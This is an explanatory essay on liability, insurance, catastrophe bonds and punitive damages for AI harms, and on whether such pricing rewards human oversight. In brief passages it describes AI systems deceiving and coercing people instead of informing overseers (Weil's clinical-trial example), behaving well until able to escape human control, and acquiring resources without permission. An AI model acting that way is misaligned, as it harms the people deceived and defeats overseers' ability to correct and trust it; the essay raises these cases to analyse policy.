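The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislators to adopt. The first applies only to disasters. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from a single event or add up over twelve months.

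The bill would make only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models liable, not deployers or users. Victims would not have to prove a defect or negligence. The bill would also cancel any contract that forces a customer to cover a frontier developer's liability, and it would bar developers from arguing that a model acted on its own.

The summary lists no insurance requirement. The largest developers could pay for some disasters above the threshold, but the bill would not change the cap for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. It also would not affect the $20 million firm, because it exempts deployers and a $100 million accident would usually fall below the threshold.

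The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. This would help a victim injured by a deployer with few assets if a court also found the developer responsible. A developer that might have to pay for its customers' accidents would have a reason to ask how those customers supervise the system, or whether they are insured.

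### Insurers in place of hired certifiers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring frontier AI developers to carry insurance, as an alternative to licensed private certifiers. These certifiers, which their supporters call independent verification organizations, would check whether AI companies meet safety goals set by the government. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five of them from July 2027, and a certificate will count as evidence in a lawsuit. A similar Ohio bill was still in committee in early August. California's version, SB 813, failed this session.

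Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay the certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other issuers of securities could shop around for the credit-rating agency most likely to approve their securities, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. He expects certifiers to face the same pressure. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that was too lenient, but it would need experts who could recognise the leniency, and the shortage of such experts was a reason for using private certifiers.

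Under his plan, the law would set a minimum amount of cover, and the insurer would do the certifier's job. It could hire the same specialists, and it would lose money if they missed a danger. The government would only have to check that insurers could pay claims and followed the usual rules of conduct. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk when the developer made a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

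Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods. It started in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks the arrangement still works because their customers want safe products for themselves. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, so he doesn't expect its customers to create the same pressure for safety.

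Weil's proposal doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because developers would still choose their insurers. An insurer that asks fewer questions can win customers and make money until the claims arrive, as happened with cyber insurance. If such an insurer covers 500 deployers, each with a 2% chance of a major accident every year, it can expect about ten claims a year and will soon discover that its prices are too low. But if it covers five frontier developers with the same 2% chance each, it can expect one claim in ten years and has more than a one-in-three chance of having none in that time. His argument may therefore work better for deployers than for the developers he has in mind.

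He accepts that insurance will not make anyone more careful about extreme catastrophes, because the insurer could not pay for one either. For those risks, he would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, alongside public oversight. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents.

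CSIS proposes letting licensed certifiers provide the information insurers need to set prices. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the certifier idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. The two proposals are still compatible if the insurer, rather than the company under review, chooses the certifier.

### What ordinary policies exclude

Most companies that deploy AI today rely on business policies that never mention it. Insurers and their customers generally assume that these policies cover AI accidents, although insurers have not charged for them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call this silent coverage. They warn that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. (Trout's employer,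 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, sells policies for AI agents.)

Silent coverage may not last. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and in July it confirmed that it was drafting others for AI agents. CSIS says that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests.

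W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a claim just because the person suing it alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the accident. Other insurers add a sub-limit, which covers AI losses only up to a small part of the policy's total limit.

Insurers with approved exclusions for AI can choose whether to use them, and some may not. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. CSIS expects the next round of policy renewals to show how many insurers use theirs.

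CSIS also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight common types of business policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure somewhat overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Ordinary liability policies still generally cover injuries and physical property damage, and the gaps are mostly in other kinds of harm, such as financial losses.

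### Specialist policies and what underwriters ask for

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. CSIS describes these:

| Seller | What the policy is for | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (since 2018) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed standard | Munich Re and the customer agree the standard in advance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
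| AIUC | AI agents that pass its safety standard | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large deployers |
| AXA XL (since 2024) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

Some of these policies would do little for a stranger injured by an autonomous system. For example, a policy that pays a lender when its screening tool makes too many errors protects the lender. AXA XL's version also excludes businesses that use another company's service, such as ChatGPT, which are the customers least able to inspect the model.

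The seller of a policy may not be the company that pays the claims. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, so it designs and sells policies while other insurers provide the money. Weil's argument works only if whoever judges the risk loses money when the judgement is wrong, so a law based on it would have to make agents share the losses.

Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures only customers that meet its own standard, with outside tests every quarter. Its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, recommends recording which financial actions an agent can take, how much money it can move and how fast, which sensitive records it can read, and how long it would take to notice and reverse an error.

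Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. AIUC would want to see that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that the amount it can refund is limited, and that a log records each action. A tester would then try to make the agent break those rules. AIUC's standard makes human approval of sensitive actions optional. AIUC recommends another assessment when the shop changes the model, the agent's permissions or how humans oversee it.

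Such tests are more demanding than the questionnaires that cyber insurers used, and they could make up for the shortage of past claims. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the scores in setting prices. It is too early to know whether companies with good scores will have fewer accidents.

### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers usually estimate future claims from past ones, but there are few past claims for AI and their sizes vary enormously. CSIS cites both a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of such figures would not be much use for setting a premium. According to the Geneva Association, generative AI fails the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable in three ways: the size of the average loss, the largest possible loss, and what insurers can't find out about their customers.

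More data would help, but it may go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Claims involving last year's customer-service agents may be of little use in judging this year's agents, which can spend money and change a company's records.

A fault in one widely used model could also cause accidents at thousands of businesses at once, because three companies' models are behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of cover to each of 1,000 deployers, and each deployer has a 1% chance a year of an accident that uses all of it. On average, the insurer pays $50 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, it will hardly ever pay more than $100 million in one year.

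Now suppose all 1,000 deployers depend on the same model, and the accidents happen only when that model fails. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $5 billion in the other. It has to keep that $5 billion available. If holding the money costs 5% a year, premiums rise by $250 million in total, and each deployer pays about $300,000 a year for cover with an expected payout of $50,000.

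Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at the model's supplier. That would make policies cheaper and easier to find. But if a law required insurance and allowed this exclusion, a hospital could comply and still have no cover for a fault that affected every hospital using the same triage model.

Unclear law also makes premiums harder to set. An insurer needs to know whether a court would blame its customer, the developer or both, and how careful the customer had to be. Britain's rule for self-driving cars removes most of this uncertainty by making the motor insurer pay first.

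### A new market or a ban

A legal duty to insure can amount to a ban if nobody sells the insurance. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its allies stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance. Almost all major oil ports required ships to have this insurance to unload, and Iran's oil exports plummeted.

Insurers don't seem to need a legal duty to insure to find customers for AI cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. CSIS thinks insurers are holding back because they don't yet know how to price the risk. If that is right, a broad duty to insure introduced now would mostly lead to very high prices or no offers of cover.

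The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated, according to CSIS, which disagrees with them. They argue that existing policies already pay some claims and that a specialist market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. Weil points out that insurers covered the first satellites without any record of satellite losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure and less to developers who let them look more closely. He says the system is working if a company can't afford its premium, because it is steering the company away from something too dangerous.

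That last argument is right only if the premium reflects the danger. A deployer in the shared-model example might abandon a useful system because of the $250,000 it would pay towards the insurer's idle capital, even though its own expected accident costs are only $50,000. Some of that $250,000 is a real cost of depending on the same model as everyone else, and it might encourage some deployers to choose a different one. But a premium can also be high because the insurer knows too little about the risk, and then it would close safe businesses along with dangerous ones.

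China is trying to increase the supply of insurance first. In March 2026 four government agencies issued guidelines that named AI as a priority for specialized insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. The country's largest property insurer, which the state controls, has tried out policies that cover claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's rights. These measures may help more firms buy cover, but state-supported cover could repeat the mistake of the American fuel-tank funds if careful and careless firms pay the same price.

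A duty to insure that began with injuries and physical damage would be much less likely to act as a ban, since ordinary policies still tend to cover both. Lawmakers could add financial losses later, as insurers learn to price them, and let firms use a bond or their own money where no insurer will offer cover. They would also have to bar the new AI exclusions from policies that count towards the duty.

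Insurers already sell enough cover to matter to some deployers. AIUC's limit of $50 million is just above the roughly $47 million of cover that would make the $20 million firm keep human review, if the premium fully reflected the difference review makes. With Armilla's $25 million, review would be worth only $675,000 a year to the firm. To cover the full $80 million that its victims could otherwise lose, the firm would have to combine policies from several insurers, and each insurer would need to know whether the firm's reviewers were doing their job.

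## Losses larger than a firm or its insurer can pay

Shareholders can pay only what they own, a bond pays only up to its face value, and an insurance policy pays only up to its limit. A rich parent company or a group of insurers could still pay for a $100 million accident, but a fault in a model that millions of people use could cost thousands of times as much.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing cover for AI agents, gives an example of a fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would affect every customer at once, costing each an average of $50,000. For an insurer with 10 million customers, this would add an average of $5 billion a year to claims, but $500 billion in the year the fault occurred. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated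 $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even at a net cost of only 3% a year, a developer that had to deposit $125 billion in advance would lose $3.75 billion annually.

### How American nuclear power pays for accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people thought that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, and in return the law caps what they pay.

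The first layer of cover is $500 million of ordinary insurance for each site, provided by a pool of insurers. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The second layer applies only if an accident costs more than $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They may also owe a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the act doesn't specify a source of funds.

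Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor does $5 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the other $4.5 billion, split among the reactors that share the cost, comes to $47.4 million each. Current federal regulations (eCFR) cap payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the victims would wait until the second year for the last of the money.

These charges resemble the assessments on shareholders of failed banks, except that most of the money comes from competitors. They should be easier to collect. Bank receivers recovered only about half of what they assessed, but a reactor owner has to prove every year that it could pay, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit or its cash flow. If it still doesn't pay, the commission can pay on its behalf and take a lien on all its property. Collection hasn't been tested, because no American accident has exceeded the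 first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

The equal split gives a careless operator little direct reason to improve, because that operator pays only one ninety-fifth of the excess, but it gives every operator a reason to watch the others. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the company's board and the regulator, which got both executives fired. The second layer is not the only reason for this vigilance, because a bad accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every reactor.

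### Trout's case for copying it, and the subsidy objection

Trout would make developers of frontier AI models liable, even when they are not at fault, for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. The developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it.

He argues that insurance would correct for developers' optimism as well as their limited assets. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, but their premiums would be based on someone else's estimate of it. He also expects insurers to pool their money because the risk is so large. They could then inspect developers without losing them to a less demanding rival, which is what cyber insurers feared would happen with their own customers.

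Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Price-Anderson would cap liability for a similar accident in the United States at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own second-layer charges.

Suppose one reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $90 billion. The cap would spare the industry about $74 billion of that, which is worth roughly $740,000 a year, or two-thirds of the average premium. Someone else would have to bear that $74 billion if the accident happened. Trout and colleagues point out that the system has brought the government a modest amount of revenue so far, which doesn't answer the objection.

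Trout's main reply is that a company's assets limit what it can pay, with or without a cap. If developers must insure up to a cap well above what they own, they have more at stake than they do today. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make them more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. But doing less may be the right result if an activity isn't worth its risks, like the nuclear plant that the electricity company in Shavell's example shouldn't build. Trout also thinks frontier AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable, which is in effect an argument for a subsidy.

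Exclusive liability could weaken oversight by deployers. A hospital that dropped its reviewers would owe nothing to the victims of a catastrophe those reviewers would have prevented. Although the developer might recover some money from the hospital under their contract, the developer would have a stronger reason to insist on proper review before selling the system.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for risks that no private insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. By contrast, the fees the government charged for nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one.

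The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Experts would also predict how others will answer, and earn more for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 10% will call a disaster likely but 30% do, those 30% get a bonus. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most others answer honestly. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

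Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether governments should use public money to underwrite private technological risks when the technology doesn't clearly provide a public good. Fees that accurately reflect the risk would partly address this concern, but taxpayers would still have to pay if a disaster happened before enough fees had built up to cover it.

### Making rival developers pay

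If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, Friedman would require the other developers to pay the rest in proportion to how risky they were. He suggests estimating each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue.

Suppose five equally risky developers have $50 billion each, and one causes $150 billion of harm. It loses everything, and the other four pay $25 billion each. Now suppose a safety programme costing $400 million a year would cut that developer's yearly chance of causing the disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

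| Who gains from the safety programme | Gain per year under limited liability | Gain per year with shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that pays for it | $250 million | $250 million |
| Each of its four rivals | none | $125 million |
| All five together | $250 million | $750 million |

The developer still won't pay for the programme alone, because it can lose only $50 billion under either rule. But its rivals now gain a combined $500 million a year, so they have reason to press for the programme or help pay for it. The developer is $150 million short and no single rival gains that much, so at least two rivals would have to cooperate. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make such agreements easier.

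He recognizes that developers might take more risks if others will pay for the damage. The simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He also considers charging them earlier, for instance to save a developer close to a safety breakthrough, and making that developer repay them over time. His formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

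An industry mutual could organize this cooperation and pay for shared safety research. Trout and colleagues propose one for frontier AI developers in their 2026 report. They point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to members' own plants and requires them to submit to the industry's inspections.

Trout and colleagues propose layered cover, in which private insurers and the industry would pay the first losses and the government would pay whatever exceeded them. In return, the government could charge premiums and set security requirements. It could also share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models with insurers. The terms matter because government cover can create moral hazard. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has done so.

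### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays for a disaster with money that investors have put up in advance. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil (2026) propose such bonds for AI developers and suggest that regulators could make them a condition of a licence.

Suppose a developer arranges a three-year, $500 million bond. Investors pay that money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If the disaster described in the bond happens, the money goes towards paying for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back after three years.

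Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. At 12%, the developer pays $60 million a year on a $500 million bond, for cover with an average payout of $10 million a year. If the disaster happens at the end of the third year, the developer has paid $180 million and the bond provides $500 million.

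Part of the coupon would depend on an independent rating of the developer's safety. If better safeguards cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% a year and the rating reflects this, the coupon falls from 12% to 6%, which saves the developer $30 million a year. But if the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the safeguards reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year. The developer's saving is only 3% of that because the bond covers so little of the loss.

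The first bonds would probably be small. Reti and Weil calculate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is only 4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful because catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors know much less about frontier AI than developers do.

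Investors also tend to like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares, so they might demand a higher coupon on bonds that cover one. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

The bond's terms must also specify what triggers payment. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids disputes over who was responsible but makes payment depend less on each developer's own conduct.

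In a variant called an AI risk bond, each developer writes its own definition of the events that trigger a payment. Investors keep their money when a bond doesn't pay out, so they should accept a lower return for a narrow definition that rarely triggers a payment. Supporters, however, expect investors to demand a higher return if the definition is too narrow or vague. Victims need a broad definition, so a regulator would probably have to set a minimum.

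### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

A court can't collect enough money after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that firms pay for the risk after a smaller accident. If an accident suggested that the same system could have caused far more harm, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

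He explains the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* with the example of an AI system that is running a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't find enough patients. Instead of telling its human overseers, the system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. Ordinary damages would pay for their illness, but not for the risk that a system willing to behave like this might cause a much larger disaster.

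Each patient would receive punitive damages of

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

where N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, CP is that patient's own loss and CT is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how much the precautions that would have protected this patient would also reduce the larger risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all victims. If precautions that halved the patient's expected harm cut the larger risk by only 10%, EP would be 0.2.

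Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a jury valued humanity at 20 years of world output, or roughly $2,000 trillion, N would be $2 billion. A hundred patients who had each lost $1 million would then receive an average of $20 million in punitive damages. If the jury instead valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, N would be $80 billion and the average award $800 million. Few firms could pay $80 billion, so the punitive damages could themselves be too large to collect.

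The formula also has to allow for dangerous systems that never have a smaller accident. If only one in ten has one, a developer that would have to pay $2 billion after such an accident can expect, before deployment, to pay an average of only $200 million. CT can correct for this if it measures the harm that the developer should have expected before deployment. But Weil also suggests estimating the harm that the system has done, which would leave the developer paying too little.

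Trout objects that such damages would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Trout also argues that accidents that reveal the larger risk may be hard to find, that courts would have to make very uncertain estimates, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about the larger danger. He therefore wants courts setting punitive damages to give heavy weight to how closely an accident is related to that danger. This helps only after an accident, so a developer that prevents every small accident pays nothing. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he also describes a more capable system that might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, by which point punitive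 damages would be too late.

### When the industry is bankrupt, or nobody is left

Suppose the disaster does $300 billion of harm, and the five developers in the earlier example have $250 billion between them. Or suppose it kills everyone, so nobody is left to sue or pay.

| Measure | Who pays, and when | If the disaster bankrupts the industry | If nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style charges | All operators, afterwards | Victims get what is left, up to the cap | Nobody pays |
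| Shared liability | Rival developers, afterwards | At least $50 billion goes unpaid | Nobody pays |
| Catastrophe bond | The developer pays coupons in advance, and investors bear the loss afterwards | The bond pays in full, but it is small | The coupon ignores this risk |
| Government cover | Developers pay fees in advance, and taxpayers bear the loss afterwards | The government pays | The fee can still deter |
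| Punitive damages | The responsible firm, after a smaller accident | They deter only if a smaller accident came first | They deter only if a smaller accident came first |

The developers would probably have much less than $250 billion after the disaster, because much of their value depends on investors' confidence in AI. Double liability had the same weakness in the Depression. A catastrophe bond avoids this problem because its money is already in safe assets.

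Paying victims might also cover only a small part of the damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which property damage was only $42 billion. Insurers then stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted building projects. An AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. Courts would award little or nothing for most of that loss, so developers would have no reason to take it into account even if they could pay for it.

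Investors have no reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction, since the money would be worthless to them whether or not the bond paid out. The coupon can discourage firms from taking that risk only if the safeguards that prevent smaller disasters also prevent extinction. Trout's government fee doesn't depend on anyone collecting money later, so it could include the risk directly if the experts could estimate it.

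### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that AI companies should pay everyone whose life they put at risk before they take the risk, as if they were buying permission. A company that might kill everyone keeps the profits if things go well and can't compensate anybody if they don't. Soares considers this a form of theft.

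Forecasters put the chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100 at 0.38%. One commenter estimated that, if the world is worth 20 years of its output, companies would owe about $100 billion a year until 2100 for this risk, or about $12 a year for each person alive.

The same commenter and other readers raised several objections:

- Nobody agrees on the probability, so whoever set the price would have wide discretion to punish activities they disliked.
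- Some people wouldn't accept the risk for any amount of money. If everyone had to consent, a single rich person could stop the whole industry.
- A company could offer humanity a slightly larger share of the wealth it hoped to create and change nothing about how it behaved.
- If companies had to pay in cash, the price could prevent something with a small chance of catastrophe and a very large chance of making everyone much better off.

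A price set by a government would solve the problem of the person who refuses, but the trade would no longer be voluntary. In practice the price would be a tax on dangerous AI development, much like Trout's fee, except that the money would go to everyone at risk. The tax would have to vary with each company's risk, because if every company paid the same amount, a company would save nothing by becoming safer.

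Soares replied that he was defending a principle, not a finished policy. He doubts that governments could run such a scheme and would prefer that they jointly stop AI development until researchers understand it better.

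## Whether these measures would favour firms that keep human oversight

A premium, fee or tax that varies with risk gives a company a reason to become safer. It helps firms that keep human oversight only if the oversight is what makes them safer, and only if the firms that drop it end up paying more. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. Human oversight lowers a firm's expected losses.
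2. Whoever sets the price can tell real oversight from nominal oversight.
3. The difference in price is larger than the saving from removing people.
4. Careless firms lose ground before they dominate the market.
5. Rivals can't escape the rule.

Most of the measures need all five conditions. A cash deposit can work without the second, because the owners lose their money after an accident whether or not anyone has checked on the reviewers.

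### When a second look helps

Human review lowers losses if reviewers catch more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI system renews 10,000 prescriptions and gets 100 wrong. A physician checks them all and catches 60 of the mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules one in 200 of the correct decisions, which adds about 50 mistakes. The total falls from 100 to about 90.

If the developer then improves the system so that it gets only 50 wrong, the same physician, working as well as before, catches 30 mistakes and still adds about 50. Her review now raises the total from 50 to 70. By that count it does harm, but the count ignores how serious each mistake is. A wrongly refused refill usually means a delay, while a wrongly approved one can put a patient in hospital, so a review that adds small mistakes may still be worth having if it stops the dangerous ones.

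How well people review also depends on the job. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the safety institute that American car insurers support, describes the trouble with cars that drive themselves but need a person to watch. Watching is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and many trust the system too much. They may then have a second or two to react. A pharmacist checking a prescription, by contrast, has the patient's details in front of her and can take as long as she needs.

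Evidence from medicine suggests that doctors are not always right when they disagree with a machine. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, told the state about a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Its AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1% of cases and the clinician better in 9.3%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study compared the AI with clinicians but did not test whether a clinician who checks the AI improves on it.

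### Cars that are safer without a driver

Driverless cars are the strongest evidence that insurance may not protect human oversight. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, many of which had automatic braking and similar aids.

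IIHS has since reached a similar conclusion with crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

An insurer would charge a taxi company less for removing its drivers if it believed that driverless taxis led to fewer claims. Suppose liability cover for a taxi with a human driver costs $8,000 a year. If claims against a driverless taxi are just as large but 90% rarer, a fair premium is $800. The company then saves $7,200 a year on insurance, in addition to the driver's wages.

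The figures compare the machine with people who drive by themselves, so they are less useful for deciding whether a person should supervise it. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened with a person supervising, but IIHS calculated a crash rate only for driverless operation. A company can also remove the driver without removing all oversight, as Germany's rule on technical supervisors shows.

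Insurers also couldn't assume that results from one city would hold in another. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven fewer miles, it was 4% above. An insurer that gave San Francisco cars the Phoenix discount would collect little more than a third of the premiums it needed. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. And because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a bad update could cause a cluster of crashes that insurers couldn't predict from past claims.

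Even so, the first premise does not hold as a general rule. Where the machine is safer without human oversight, an accurate premium is lower for the firm that lets it work alone.

### How an insurer could recognize real oversight

Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer ask a company that deploys AI agents whether the system recommends actions or carries them out. They also suggest asking who is responsible for managing its risks, what those people are allowed to do about them, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. The insurer should ideally also find out how often reviewers override the system and how often their corrections take effect.

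An override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose reviewers overrule one decision in 1,000. They may be catching every mistake if the system makes one in 1,000, but they are missing at least 95% of them if it makes 20. The insurer also needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong, which it could get by having outsiders check a sample of decisions or by planting errors.

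Insurers can't rely on asking the company either. Trout and colleagues warn that customers often fill in insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes through misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose. They would prefer insurers to get records from the companies that supply the models. These records can show whether the system stopped for human approval when it was supposed to. The records would also have to show how long each approval took, because someone who approves a decision every four seconds, with little time to review it, will still leave a complete set of approvals.

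The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wants companies to test whether staff can pause an agent, restrict it or return it to a safe state. It also wants a log of the agent's actions and of approvals, overrides and exceptions. It would not rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the agent reached a decision.

One of the most developed insurance standards for AI agents leaves human approval of sensitive actions optional. That is sensible if limits on what an agent can do prevent the same losses more cheaply, but it means the standard doesn't require the kind of oversight that these measures are supposed to protect.

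A company may even have a reason to keep reviewers who can't do any real reviewing. Suppose the $20 million firm in the running example replaces its $1 million review with a clerk who approves everything, costs $100,000 a year and prevents no accidents. If its insurer gives the full $1.2 million discount to any firm with a reviewer, the firm gains $1.1 million a year from the clerk. Real review would gain it only $500,000 (the discount plus $300,000 in avoided losses, minus the $1 million cost of the review). After an accident, the firm can also blame the clerk for approving the decision. If courts treated any human signature as proof of care, this arrangement would be even more attractive.

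### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is a rare example of a government setting terms for companies that want to reduce human review. Its AI office can suspend specific state rules, usually for 12 months, for a company that wants to test an AI system. Several companies have used this to let AI renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health has used it to let AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, reduces physician review of prescription renewals in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each one afterwards. After that, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage, so that physicians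 must check 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that before a company enrols a patient, it must either have malpractice cover that explicitly includes risks from the AI's decisions or insure itself. The sixteen sections of Doctronic's agreement require "financial resources" but don't mention insurance. The insurance requirement may have applied separately, because the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to submit their insurance policy before they negotiate an agreement. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm's commentary, also refers to the pilot's contractual malpractice cover for AI decisions.

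Patients also keep their right to sue. Many AI companies use their terms of service to limit their liability, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from doing this for medical harm.

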